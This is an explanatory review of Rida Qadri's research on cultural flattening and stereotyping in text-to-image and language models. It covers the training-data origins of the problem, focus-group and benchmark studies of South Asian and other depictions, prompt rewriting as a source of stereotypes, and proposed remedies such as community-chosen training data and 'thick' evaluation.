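# Rida Qadri's critique of cultural flattening and stereotyping in generative AI

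## Qadri's argument and the history of colonial images behind it

Text-to-image models, usually trained on captioned images from the web, make pictures from written prompts. Since about 2022, researchers have argued that these models, and the language models behind chatbots, show non-Western cultures the way outsiders see them. Someone who asks for a street in Pakistan may repeatedly get scenes of dust and poverty, with none of the landmarks or social life that distinguish one Pakistani city from another. The usual name for this is cultural flattening, the reduction of a varied culture to a few standard features. Much of the work comes from Rida Qadri, a research scientist at Google Research, who nearly always writes with co-authors.

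### From Jakarta's drivers to image models

Qadri has a doctorate in computational urban science from MIT. Their early research was on transport, including how drivers in Jakarta worked with the ride-hailing apps Gojek and Grab. A summary on Google Research's profile page, *Rida Qadri*, contrasts two views of the city. In the platform's "View from Above", Jakarta is an orderable space of supply and demand, and drivers are interchangeable dots on a map. The "View from Within" is the drivers' own experience of the streets, which often contradicts the map. Arora (2023), in *AI and Qualitative Research*, describes an example from a talk. The apps gave jobs to the nearest driver, but drivers could not wait more than a couple of minutes outside busy malls and stations. Drivers therefore made an unofficial app that masked their GPS position, and waited about a mile away where parking was easy.

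Qadri's work on AI continues this interest in how a system's picture of people differs from what those people know. An early statement of it is *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, a short position paper by Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022). They point out that culture enters an AI system during development, through the data and the developers' norms, and matters again in use, when people judge the output by local expectations. They expect five kinds of harm when the culture built into a system clashes with those expectations. The system may work worse for some cultures, impose its developers' categories on others, miss locally offensive terms in its safety checks, violate local norms, or contribute to cultural erasure, which became the centre of Qadri's later work.

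Qadri makes this criticism while working at Google, which builds some of the models. When Qadri and three Google colleagues studied image models with South Asian participants in 2023, two of the systems they tested, Imagen and Parti, were Google's. Qadri spoke in a private capacity in a podcast interview with Asad Liaqat (2023), *How Does Generative AI Represent the Global South?*, and *Dialogues Between Technologists and the Art Worlds* (Mirowski and Qadri, 2025) carries a note that it does not represent Google policy. Working at Google gives Qadri a close view of how developers work. It also makes evidence from people outside the company more valuable, and some of the best evidence for the argument does come from them.

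### How a model learns from captioned pictures

The best-documented training set for image models is LAION-5B, from the non-profit organisation LAION. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), its makers collected links to images from an archive of public web pages, along with each image's alternative text, a short description for people who cannot see the picture. This produced 5.86 billion pairs of image and text. The method included no check on whether the photographer or caption writer knew the place in the picture.

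Training then links the words to visual features. In Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image models, the training program adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can turn pure noise into a new picture that follows a new caption. As Qadri explained to Liaqat, a prompt for a Pakistani woman therefore produces a mix of whatever appeared in the data alongside "Pakistani" and "woman".

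Developers also filter out images before training. They trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on a subset of LAION-5B, limited to images with English captions, that a separate program had scored for beauty. That program was trained mainly on ratings from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Of the 2,289 European paintings, 35 reached 6.5, a common threshold for a "high-quality" image. None of the 13,054 images of Islamic art or the 6,191 images from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached it.

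The filter favored a narrow range of styles with Western roots, but its results did not divide neatly by continent. Greek and Roman art also scored zero and had the lowest median of any department, while Japanese art did well. Part of the gap probably reflects a preference for flat, realistic pictures over photographs of pots and statues. Among the web images, captions that mentioned Asian or African people were more likely to pass the filter than captions that mentioned Europeans, perhaps because people seldom write down that someone is white.

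Nobody outside the companies can repeat this exercise for newer models. Stability AI described the training data for a 2024 version of Stable Diffusion only as a wide variety that included synthetic data and filtered public data. Any claim about what today's image models learn from is therefore partly an inference from older datasets.

### From outsiders' photographs to a standard picture

Qadri argues that generative models make outsiders' views of non-Western places seem normal by repeating them at a scale no photographer could match. Outsiders made or labelled many of the available images of these places, and models learn whatever is common in those images.

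The best numbers for the claim about outsiders come from *Flickr Africa*, by Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023). They studied the photo-sharing site Flickr because several standard computer vision datasets draw on it. They searched for each of 54 African countries by name and analysed 1.5 million images with location tags, uploaded between 2004 and 2022. For comparison, they matched four of the countries with European ones of similar population.

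The African countries had far fewer pictures. Switzerland had 129,518 located images and Sierra Leone 7,303, about one eighteenth as many. Finland had 119,901 and the Central African Republic 2,954. The researchers selected 2,000 images from each of the eight matched countries and looked up where the photographers said they lived. Foreigners took about 2.7 times as many pictures as locals in Sierra Leone, 3.7 times as many in the Central African Republic, and more than four times as many in Djibouti. They took 31% fewer than locals in Switzerland and 49% fewer in Finland and Cyprus.

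Qadri told Liaqat that this study showed tourists took most of Flickr's African pictures while locals took most of the European ones. That is true of the samples of 2,000. Across the full collection, foreigners outnumbered locals in Switzerland too, but by only 39%, compared with 329% in Sierra Leone. The method also has weaknesses, because photographers report their own location and an emigrant visiting home counts as a foreigner.

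A bigger limitation is that the study shows who took the pictures but not whether outsiders' pictures look different. Naggita and colleagues also paid crowd workers to label the content of the 16,000 sampled images, and the results for Africa and Europe were almost the same. About 90% of the pictures from each continent showed public places, 78% of the African ones and 79% of the European ones were outdoors, and 64% and 63% showed nature. These labels are too coarse to settle the matter, since none of them covers poverty, dress or which sights a visitor finds worth photographing. But so many of the pictures show public places that a model has little to learn from about life at home.

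Qadri relies more on examples than on counts when discussing labels and older collections. In *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, they and their co-authors imagine a more "inclusive" set of photographs that turns out to be taken from tourists and museum collections, with labels that favour the perspective of colonial powers over that of the communities who made the art. Qadri also used Wikipedia as an example, telling Liaqat that articles from European countries are mostly in the local language, while those about most of Africa, South Asia and East Asia are mostly in English, which suggests that the author is Western or from a particular local class.

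To explain the claim about abundance, Qadri compares the model to a majority vote. If a thousand pictures tie "great architecture" to Gothic and neoclassical buildings and five tie it to Mughal ones, the model will most likely produce a Gothic or neoclassical one. A culture can therefore be present in the data and still almost never appear in the output. The comparison simplifies a little. Image models draw samples, so if their output matched the data, a Mughal building would sometimes appear. In practice, developers tune the process so that pictures follow the prompt closely and look good, and this usually reduces variety.

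Older media also favored majority depictions, but Qadri argues that they gave people more ways to see the alternatives. Someone searching the web for pictures of Lahore can scroll through hundreds and stop at one that seems right, whereas someone using an image model gets a few pictures and can't see what else was in the data or reach it except by rewording the prompt. In the 2023 interview, Qadri gave the example of waakye, a popular dish in Ghana, which image models drew poorly even though a web search found dozens of pictures of it.

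### Why repetition matters: Hall, Said, Tuchman and Adichie

The last part of the argument, that repetition makes the outsider's view seem normal, rests mostly on media theory, mainly the work of the cultural theorist Stuart Hall. For Hall, representation is the making of meaning about people and places through words and images, and is never a copy of reality that is simply true or false. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) takes from Hall the idea of a regime of representation, a dominant system of images and stories that fixes how a social group is seen. Its power comes from many films and photographs showing the group in similar ways, and from who was able to make them.

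A picture of a dusty street in Peshawar may be accurate, since Peshawar has dusty streets. The objection applies when a model offers only dusty streets. That is harder to prove from one image, but it also means that an image's realism doesn't answer the objection.

In their 2023 paper, Qadri and colleagues see the regime that Edward Said called Orientalism at work in pictures of South Asia. Said, a literary scholar, used the word for a Western way of writing about and studying the East that took shape in the 19th century. It merged many different societies into one "Orient", portrayed as backward, passive, exotic and sexualised, and drew a line between a familiar "us" and a strange "them". Picturing the region as one simple thing made it easier for Europeans to think of it as something to govern. The phrase "outsider's gaze" comes from this tradition and describes a way of picturing a culture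 that reflects how more powerful outsiders see it. Qadri and colleagues apply the phrase to non-Western outsiders too, including powerful groups within South Asia who picture their neighbours.

The argument uses the phrase "symbolic annihilation" to describe how a group that the media leave out, or show only as a caricature, disappears from public memory even though its members are still alive. The 2022 position paper credits the phrase to George Gerbner, who studied violence on television, while Qadri's later work credits it to the sociologist Gaye Tuchman. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) derive from this idea two things that a researcher can look for in a model's output: omission, where a culture does not appear at all, and simplification, where only one side of it appears. Prabhakaran and colleagues had earlier given an example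 of simplification, in which an image model answers a prompt for a symbol of Islam with a mosque, as though Islam had no political, artistic or geographical meaning.

The 2025 paper describes simplification using a term from the Nigerian novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, the "single story". Adichie describes a Western tradition of telling African stories in which the continent is a place of negatives and darkness. The paper directly connects this tradition to colonial rule. Colonists, academics and missionaries in the early 20th century wrote of Africa as primitive, and later critics have shown how such stories helped keep colonial government in place.

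These theories explain how a repeated image could come to seem normal, but they do not establish whether AI images have had that effect. The evidence so far is mostly people's fears, based on what film and television have already done to them. Qadri described to Liaqat a more mechanical version of the worry, which is easier to check: generated pictures may go back into training and produce more of the same. Stability AI's mention of synthetic data confirms that developers train on machine-made material, though they could also choose it to add variety.

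### Film, maps and the question of intent

Qadri's work compares generative AI with two older technologies. A Pakistani participant in the 2023 study first made the comparison with photography. Some generated pictures of South Asians reminded the participant of photography's first hundred years, when lighting and developing suited white bodies better than dark ones. Qadri and colleagues then called on researchers to study image models alongside photography's history of including some people and leaving others out.

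The history supports the participant's remark and extends well past the first century. According to *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020), colour film from companies such as Kodak and Fuji often failed to capture the features of people with darker skin. Until the 1990s, photo labs set their colour balance with Kodak's "Shirley card", a reference picture of a white woman. By the time Kodak had multiracial cards and a better film on sale, digital cameras were about to replace film.

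The other comparison is with maps. The Mercator projection, a 16th-century way of drawing the globe on a flat sheet, distorts the relative sizes of the continents. According to the Communications of the ACM article, colonial powers used such maps to draw borders that separated communities and led to decades of ethnic strife. This works as an argument about abstraction, but the role of the Mercator projection in particular is less clear. A border splits a community because the map does not show the community, and a map with accurate areas would have the same defect.

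According to both comparisons, people with more power still make the tool or the archive, which then shows everyone else as those people see them. This can happen without anyone intending it. Naggita and colleagues found that the number of pictures located in a country rose with its population and internet use. In Sierra Leone, a shortage of internet connections and a supply of holidaymakers with cameras are enough to skew the data. The comparison with colonial administrators is weaker on intent, because they often did have a purpose. It can show that AI companies repeat the look of colonial images, but not that they share the aims behind them.

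### Qadri's own test for historical analogies

In September 2026, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton published *AI is (not) the new*, which gives a way to test such comparisons. They complain that people liken generative AI to the printing press, electricity or steam power without saying which property the two share. Such loose comparisons lead to policy aimed at the wrong part of the system. They ask anyone who makes one to specify the human activity that the technology enters, the principle by which it organises that activity, and the technical mechanism it uses to do so.

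They then distinguish structural effects, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent effects, which depend on choices that people could make differently. Making thousands of identical copies was a structural effect of the printing press. The split in the Catholic Church was a contingent effect, because it also required vernacular translations and the protection of local princes.

The paper's worked cases are about text, but the test also applies to pictures, and the comparison with photography passes only in part. Film and image models are both used to picture people, but their mechanisms are quite different. Film had a fault in its chemistry and calibration, which Kodak could fix by changing the product. An image model has no comparable fault. It is trained to match a collection of pictures, and the collection is lopsided. The model's pull towards the common image looks structural,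 but which image is common seems to depend on people's decisions about what goes into the data and who writes the captions. Someone who took the film analogy literally would therefore look for a technical repair when the problem is in the collection.

The test also shows that image models are worse than photography in one respect, because they hide who took the pictures they draw on. Qadri and colleagues argue that a language model obscures its sources in a similar way, so that a claim from a scholarly paper and one from a chat forum can come out in identical prose. A picture on Flickr belongs to an account, often with a home town attached, which is how *Flickr Africa* could count foreign photographers. A generated picture of Freetown has no photographer, so its viewer cannot attribute the dust and the crowds to a tourist's taste.

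This is in tension with a remedy that Qadri suggested to Liaqat in 2023: an image program could respond to a vague prompt such as "Pakistani man" with a list of ethnic and linguistic groups to choose from. By the standard of the 2026 paper, that change is superficial, because it would help users who choose from the list but leave the model's defaults as they were. The authors acknowledge that the line between structural and contingent is open to dispute. Some of the opacity they call structural might shrink if companies published their training data, since outsiders could then at least count whose photographs the newest models have learned from.

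## What studies of image and text models found

Many of Qadri's examples of flattening come from the 2023 study in which people from South Asia judged pictures of their own cultures. Qadri and colleagues recruited 36 participants who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. Each attended two 90-minute focus groups, three weeks apart, with others from the same country.

In the first session, participants discussed good and bad portrayals of their culture in the media. They then suggested prompts, which the researchers reworded and combined into a set of 120. The researchers ran each prompt on two models, assigned at random from Imagen, Parti, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, and kept the first two pictures from each. In the second session, each participant looked at the pictures for four or five prompts and explained what the models had got right and wrong.

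### Three failures in pictures of South Asia

Sometimes the models failed to depict the subject of the prompt. Heer Ranjha is a famous love story about a couple from rural Punjab. The prompt "Heer Ranjha" produced a man who one Pakistani participant thought looked like a monarch from northern India, and none of the pictures included Heer, the woman. The models also failed to reproduce the styles of well-known painters from each of the three countries, although the sample pictures in the first session had recognisably imitated Monet and Picasso.

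Image models also had cultural defaults. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. Naming a place didn't always help. Pictures of children eating street food in the Indian city of Varanasi included several light-skinned children. For South Asia, the default was India. Prompts that mentioned only "South Asia" produced clothes that Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants saw as Indian, and pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day, a holiday that honours Bengali, contained Hindi text.

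The remaining complaints were about tropes. A prompt for people spending their day in Peshawar produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws, but a Pakistani participant had hoped for markets, frescoes and old woodwork. Pictures of daily life among Dalits, the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, showed dirt and hardship but no celebrations or dancing. When prompted for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the model generated an upper-caste celebration.

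Many of the complaints, unlike those about churches, cannot be explained simply by a Western view of everyone else. Indian participants objected that "Indian food" meant North Indian food, and that pictures of Indian dancers showed upper-caste classical forms and left out folk dances. Participants described several outsider's gazes, including India's view of its neighbours and upper castes' view of Dalits. What people noticed also depended on who they were. A Dalit academic described the Dalit trope in detail, while others in the Indian groups did not mention it, and the Indian groups had less to say about the use of India to represent South Asia.

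The study can't show how common these problems were, and Qadri and colleagues make no claim about that or about the causes. Academics were the largest group, at 17 of the 36 participants, and everyone had to speak English, so the researchers think the sample leans towards the urban upper classes. They also chose the pictures, testing prompts beforehand and leaving out those that failed for reasons unrelated to culture. This saved participants' time but makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate. Some prompts combined two suggestions, such as a garment and a painter's style, and a model might fail at those because the request was complicated.

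### Asking again with different words

For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures* (2024), Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues held five focus groups with 25 Indian participants in late 2023. They ran participants' own prompts live on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and participants who disliked the result could ask for something more specific.

More specific prompts often didn't help. "Indian women in suits" produced only women in sarees, as did most other prompts about Indian women. South Bombay is one of the richest areas in the country, but "Indian woman from South Bombay" produced much the same images as "Indian woman", and some participants had thought those images showed villagers. Ghosh and colleagues call this exoticism, meaning that a model exaggerates a few features of a culture at the expense of accuracy.

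Their participants also found details from different parts of India mixed together. Images of "Indian breakfast" showed dishes from several regions on one plate, and dancers in the poses of Odissi, a classical form from eastern India, wore ornaments the participants couldn't match to any dance. Festivals and weddings looked North Indian and Hindu, as in the 2023 study. This agreement is useful because none of these researchers worked at Google, but they copied the focus-group method, recruited some participants through their own social networks, and tested only one model.

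### Counting stereotypes across countries

Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, tried to measure the problem across 135 national groups. Qadri was a co-author. They started from SeeGULL, an existing list of stereotypes about nationalities, and kept the 385 attributes that raters agreed a picture could show. "Sombrero" qualified, for example, but "kind" did not. Stable Diffusion 1.4 then made 15 pictures of people from each group. Raters marked the attributes they saw, choosing from a list that mixed the group's stereotypes with an equal number of random attributes. For each group, the researchers calculated:

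stereotypical tendency = likelihood of a stereotyped attribute ÷ likelihood of a random attribute

On average, stereotyped attributes were three times as likely to appear in the images as random attributes. For Nigerians, they were 27 times as likely. These ratios are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they seem, because they partly reflect people's ordinary appearance. The list of stereotypes includes "dark skin" and "brown", so an ordinary picture of a Sudanese person would count as stereotypical, while a random attribute such as a sombrero would seldom appear in it.

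A second test in the same paper largely avoids this problem. Jha and colleagues generated three sets of pictures for each group: a default set ("a Bangladeshi person"), a set with a stereotype in the prompt ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and a set with some other attribute ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). They measured how alike the sets were using CLIP, a program that converts pictures into lists of numbers. For 121 of the 135 groups, the default pictures were closer to the stereotyped set than to the third set. The pictures of rich and poor Bangladeshis also looked much alike, whereas those of rich and poor Swiss people looked quite different.

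The lean towards stereotypes was almost universal, but harder to escape for some nationalities than for others. The raters identified with different nationalities but all lived in the United States, which matters for an argument about outsiders because someone in Dhaka might have marked different things.

Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, measured the same resistance to prompts in another way. They prompted Stable Diffusion for people from 16 countries doing everyday things such as cooking, hiking and working, and generated 25 pictures per prompt. They compared each picture with the model's stock portrait of someone from that country. A similarity score near 1 means adding the activity to the prompt barely changed the picture.

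The average was 0.74 for 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, and 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia. Papua New Guinea had the highest score, 0.88, because images showed its people shirtless and in face paint whatever they were doing. Images of Mexicans showed them wearing sombreros even while playing football and cooking.

The gap between 0.74 and 0.40 probably overstates the general difference between richer and poorer countries. The researchers chose the three wealthy countries because earlier work had found that image models handle them well, and many of the others because earlier work had found bias. They measured similarity with CLIP, which was also trained on web data and may rate pictures of less familiar places as more alike than they are. Stereotyped details such as the sombreros can still be seen in the images without CLIP.

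The same paper has smaller case studies of groups within countries. Indigenous Americans wore feathered headgear even when the prompt asked for caps. A Muslim surgeon in India wore a religious skullcap in the operating theatre, while a Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap. These examples support the 2023 participants' view that people are also divided into insiders and outsiders within countries.

### How language models described cities

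In the January 2025 paper on cultural erasure, Qadri and colleagues looked for simplification and omission in two Google language models. To study simplification, they had PaLM write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, with five prompts per city and ten answers to each prompt. Three raters from a group of eleven, all recruited in India, read each description and marked its themes, such as culture, economy, history or social issues. A theme counted if at least two of the three marked it. They did this in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the results describe a very early model.

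Eight of the ten cities with the highest culture scores were Western, and nine of the ten with the lowest were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities with the highest economy scores were in Africa or Asia. Qadri and colleagues conclude that PaLM repeated an old division that associates the West with culture and the South with development problems.

The economy theme was significantly more common in descriptions of African cities than in those of cities on any other continent, while the culture theme was significantly less common than for Europe, North America or Latin America. The finding depends on this comparison between continents, because for Africa alone, raters found the culture theme slightly more often (21.42% of descriptions) than the economy theme (19.96%).

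One of the five prompts asked directly for a few paragraphs about the city's culture. If all the answers to that prompt, and no others, had counted as culture, each city would have scored 20%. The African average of 21.42% is barely higher, which suggests that PaLM rarely mentioned the culture of an African city unless asked. This is a guess, because the paper does not break down the scores by prompt, but if it is right, the contrast with Europe is sharper than the raw figure implies.

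The study's broad economy theme and its reliance on crowd workers also weaken its conclusion. The theme covers growth and trade as well as poverty. One of the paper's examples calls Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, a commercial nerve centre, which is a narrow description but hardly the "single story" of darkness the paper compares it to. The raters may also have recognised a famous cathedral as culture more easily than a festival in Luanda. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may lack the knowledge to judge such varied places.

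### Which cities appeared in travel advice

To study omission, the same researchers asked PaLM 2 for travel advice, with prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" They covered seven interests and four kinds of application, including a chatbot and a tutor, and collected ten answers for each combination, 280 in all. For some of the 22 regions, the table shows the share of answers that named at least one city there.

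| Region | Answers naming a city there | Most common city, as a share of the region's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | Rome, 39% |
| Western Europe | 41.1% | Paris, 94% |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7% | Tokyo, 49% |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% | London, 100% |
| Southern Asia | 8.9% | Varanasi, 68% |
| South-eastern Asia | 7.9% | Bangkok, 67% |
| Eastern Europe | 7.9% | Prague, 73% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 2.9% | Sydney, 100% |
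| Northern Africa | 2.9% | Marrakech, 60% |

Eight regions never appeared: Western, Eastern and Central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, and the three island regions of the Pacific. Southern Asia appeared mainly for travellers seeking spiritual journeys, and Eastern Europe only for those interested in architecture.

Qadri and colleagues interpret these results as erasure, but the popularity of a few tourist cities could explain many of them. Northern Europe scored well only because of London, and the model's answers never included Stockholm, Copenhagen or Dublin. Australia and New Zealand, which are rich and English-speaking, scored no higher than Northern Africa, while Eastern Asia almost matched Western Europe. A simple preference for the West would not produce that order. The prompts also called for one city, which favours the most famous answer.

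Popularity doesn't explain everything. Bangkok is among the most visited cities in the world, yet the whole of South-eastern Asia appeared in fewer than one answer in twelve. The choice of interests may also have mattered, since a question about museums favours cities with famous museums. Comparing the answers with visitor numbers for each interest would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't do this. Even if popularity were the only cause, someone relying on the advice would still never hear of a city in West Africa.

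### What has improved in newer image models

Companies have since released newer versions of all these models, and the clearest improvement is in drawing specific objects. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers judged pictures from five models against standards that the relevant communities helped set. Most pictures still failed, but GPT-Image-1, the newest of the five, produced the most acceptable ones. It often gave the mridangam, a South Indian drum, its characteristic features, though it sometimes added decoration that did not belong. Its sarees had the right colour and material but did not always hang properly.

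For *Going PLACES* (2026), people in several countries of the Global South tried to provoke failures in image models. The most common failure was still that models drew culturally significant objects incorrectly, sometimes substituting the nearest Western equivalent. Models also added signs of poverty when the prompt implied high social status, much as they had in the pictures of South Bombay. Because the participants were looking for failures, their reports show that these problems persist but not how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

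### A new source of stereotypes

The most detailed recent audit examined prompt rewriting, which earlier studies had missed. Many commercial image systems use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it, usually without showing the user the result. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They started with 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and added a place to each ("a living room in Italy"), written in a language of that place. With 31 combinations of place and language, this made 8,960 prompts.

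The researchers first measured how much naming a place changed the rewritten prompt, compared with the version that named no place. Naming the United States changed it least in all three systems, followed by Britain, so the systems' cultural default was closest to the United States. Language might explain some of this, because the prompts with no place were also in English. But Germany came third with prompts in German, ahead of Australia and India with prompts in English.

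They then measured flattening, using the words that the rewriting step added for each place:

flattening score = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Prevalence is the share of those words that are distinctive to the place. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. A place scores high if the system adds the same few words whatever the topic.

Switzerland and Finland had the highest scores. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in nearly every prompt, including prompts about politics and advertising. Egypt was associated with pyramids and hieroglyphs, Saudi Arabia with deserts, and Mexico with sombreros and mariachi.

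That result fits poorly with any account in which flattening happens mainly to poorer or formerly colonised countries. The content of the stereotype may matter more than the amount of flattening. Jha and colleagues found in 2024 that the most offensive depictions were mainly of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia, while those of Swedes, Danes and Norwegians were among the least offensive.

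To test whether the rewriting caused the stereotypes in the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts for four English-speaking settings to two image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos for Australia and pubs for Britain became distinctive features only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, and the rewriting then added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

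Qadri's explanation of stereotypes in image models starts with captioned photographs, many taken by outsiders. Urman and colleagues' results suggest that these photographs are only part of the cause in newer systems, because a language model trained on text can add the stereotype before the image is generated. For India, both the photographs and the text seem to contribute.

Comparisons with the older studies also depend heavily on the list of stereotypes. *SoS* (2026) checked newer pictures against SeeGULL, the list that Jha and colleagues had used. Pictures from the FLUX model, with prompts in Chinese, contained 61.9% of the visual stereotypes listed for China. Prompts in Finnish produced none for Finland, but the list has only one, the sauna, so the measure could miss other stereotypes, such as snow in every picture.

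The format of an image can also affect how much bias it shows. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested several recent models, including GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, on photographs, storyboards and comics. Nano Banana 2's bias score was 27.5 percentage points higher for comics than for photographs. The study covered social bias in general, not cultural bias specifically, but it suggests that tests using single photographs may miss stereotypes that appear in narrative images.

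### What newer language models leave out

Language models still recommend a small part of the world. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek all ranked the United States as the top travel destination more often than any other country. France receives more foreign visitors, so tourist numbers alone don't explain that ranking. DeepSeek differed from the American models on weekend trips, for which it favoured European cities.

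Models also leave out many countries when giving more consequential advice. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested university recommendations from three open models. Llama-3.1-8B had the widest range, covering 48% of the world's countries, while Gemma covered 17.4%. Larger models may do better.

Research reviewed in *Web search in Latin America* (2026) partly supports the tourist-city explanation, because language models over-recommend places that are already in demand. But the models also suggest fewer places, in less detail, when a user asks about a poorer country. Fame does not easily explain this, because the user has already chosen the country. These newer studies mostly count which places appear, so they do not show whether current models still mention culture less often in descriptions of African cities than of European ones.

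## Whether more data and better benchmarks can fix the problem

A company that hears from a focus group that its model draws Peshawar badly can't easily tell whether the next version does better. A benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the results, lets the company check. It can run the benchmark after every change, compare its model with a competitor's, and train for a higher score. But failures that no test covers are easy to miss. For example, according to *CultureScore* (Rani, 2026), a common measure of video quality gives the same score whether a video shows a correct namaste, the Indian greeting with joined palms, or a handshake in its place.

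Workshops alone can't keep up. The 2023 focus groups covered only three countries, and companies have since replaced every model they judged.

### How one benchmark scores culture

*Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) introduces CUBE, a benchmark that measures two abilities in image models. Cultural awareness is whether a model can draw a named thing from a particular country, such as a temple or a dish. Cultural diversity is whether it draws a range of things when the prompt leaves the choice open.

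To make the list of things, a program started from general entries in the public database Wikidata, such as "dish", and followed links to more specific entries until it reached ones with a country attached. GPT-4 models removed mistakes and added well-known items that were missing. This produced about 300,000 items of food, landmarks and art (including clothing) from eight countries. For the awareness test, the researchers chose 1,000 popular items, and people from each country rated how well the pictures matched them, from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for Google's Imagen 2:

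| Country | Food | Landmarks | Art and clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| United States | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| India | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Italy | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Turkey | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Japan | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Brazil | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Nigeria | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Kannen and colleagues conclude that models do worse for the Global South, and name Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria, but Japan and India don't fit this pattern. Some of the differences between countries may come from the raters, since each country had its own. Brazilian raters gave pictures of Brazilian food 4.4 for realism, while American raters gave pictures of American food 2.2, which suggests that the groups used the scale differently.

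Comparing two models within one country avoids that problem. Imagen 2 matched or beat Stable Diffusion XL in 22 of the 24 combinations of country and subject. The exceptions were American food and American art, a pattern that a focus group would have been very unlikely to find.

For diversity, a program matches each picture to the closest item on the list and looks up where it comes from. The score is then:

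cultural diversity = average picture quality × (effective number of different origins ÷ number of pictures)

The effective number is lower when a few origins dominate. If a prompt for landmarks produces four in France and four in Italy, the effective number of countries is 2, and the second part of the formula is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. Eight landmarks from eight countries would give 1. Researchers can also calculate the score for continents or for individual items.

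This score would expose a model that answers every request for a monument with a European one. But eight tourist sights from eight countries would also get full marks for variety, so the score does not detect an outsider's gaze. The quality part of the score comes from a program trained on which pictures people preferred, which could bring in those people's tastes, as the beauty filter did for LAION.

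### Training on pictures chosen by local people

Once a benchmark has found a gap, the obvious remedy is better training data. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) tried this in *SCoFT* with a very small collection called CCUB. They asked people who had lived for at least five years in China, India, Korea, Mexico or Nigeria to supply captioned pictures of traditional and modern subjects such as food, clothing and festivals. They collected 150 to 200 pictures for each country, some taken by the contributors and others found through Google.

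A model trained further on so few pictures tends to copy them. The SCoFT method penalises copying and uses the model's own mistakes as bad examples. For each picture in the collection, the original model generates others with the same layout. Training then pushes new output towards the contributed picture and away from the generated ones.

The researchers applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early model. They asked 51 people from the five countries to rank pictures from four versions, with 1 as the best. The original model's average rank for how well the pictures represented their culture was 3.07, and the full method's was 1.84. For offensiveness, the averages were 3.07 and 1.78. The order was the same in every country except India, where a version trained without the bad examples came first.

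The original model scored highest on an automatic measure of how well pictures match their prompts, so a company that relied on this measure would have rejected the version people preferred. Better automatic measures exist, but they are still rough. *CAIRE* (2026) introduced one whose correlation with human ratings of cultural relevance was 0.56 on one set of pictures and 0.66 on another.

The SCoFT result is encouraging because a few hundred pictures changed a model trained on a vast number. But the rankings show only that the generated pictures improved, not that they were good. The survey also didn't include a model trained on ordinary web pictures of the same countries, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from having local people choose the training pictures.

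Missing data isn't always the cause, either. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) reports that image models already contain cultural knowledge that they under-use. Adjusting certain units inside the network made pictures more faithful to a culture, according to both a test and human viewers. Data remedies such as CCUB and CUBE are also highly resource-intensive, according to *Culture-TRIP* (2025).

### Ryle's wink

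Qadri objects that researchers treat such tests as a measure of how well a picture represents a culture, when the tests measure only whether it contains the right object.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a wink to explain a similar difference in 1968. A thin description records that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the person meant by it, which might be a signal to a friend, a flirtation or a parody of someone else's wink. These winks could all look identical in a photograph. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later applied the idea to the study of cultures.

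Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to testing in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. Thin evaluation scores output on features that can be counted or checked against a fixed right answer, while thick evaluation is based on what the output means to the people depicted, using their own categories and discussion. They also draw on the social scientist Alondra Nelson, who in 2023 called for "thick alignment", which applies the same idea to fitting AI systems to human values. Their examples of the usual approach include CUBE, and they list ViSAGe, which Qadri co-authored, among the studies that leave "representation" largely undefined.

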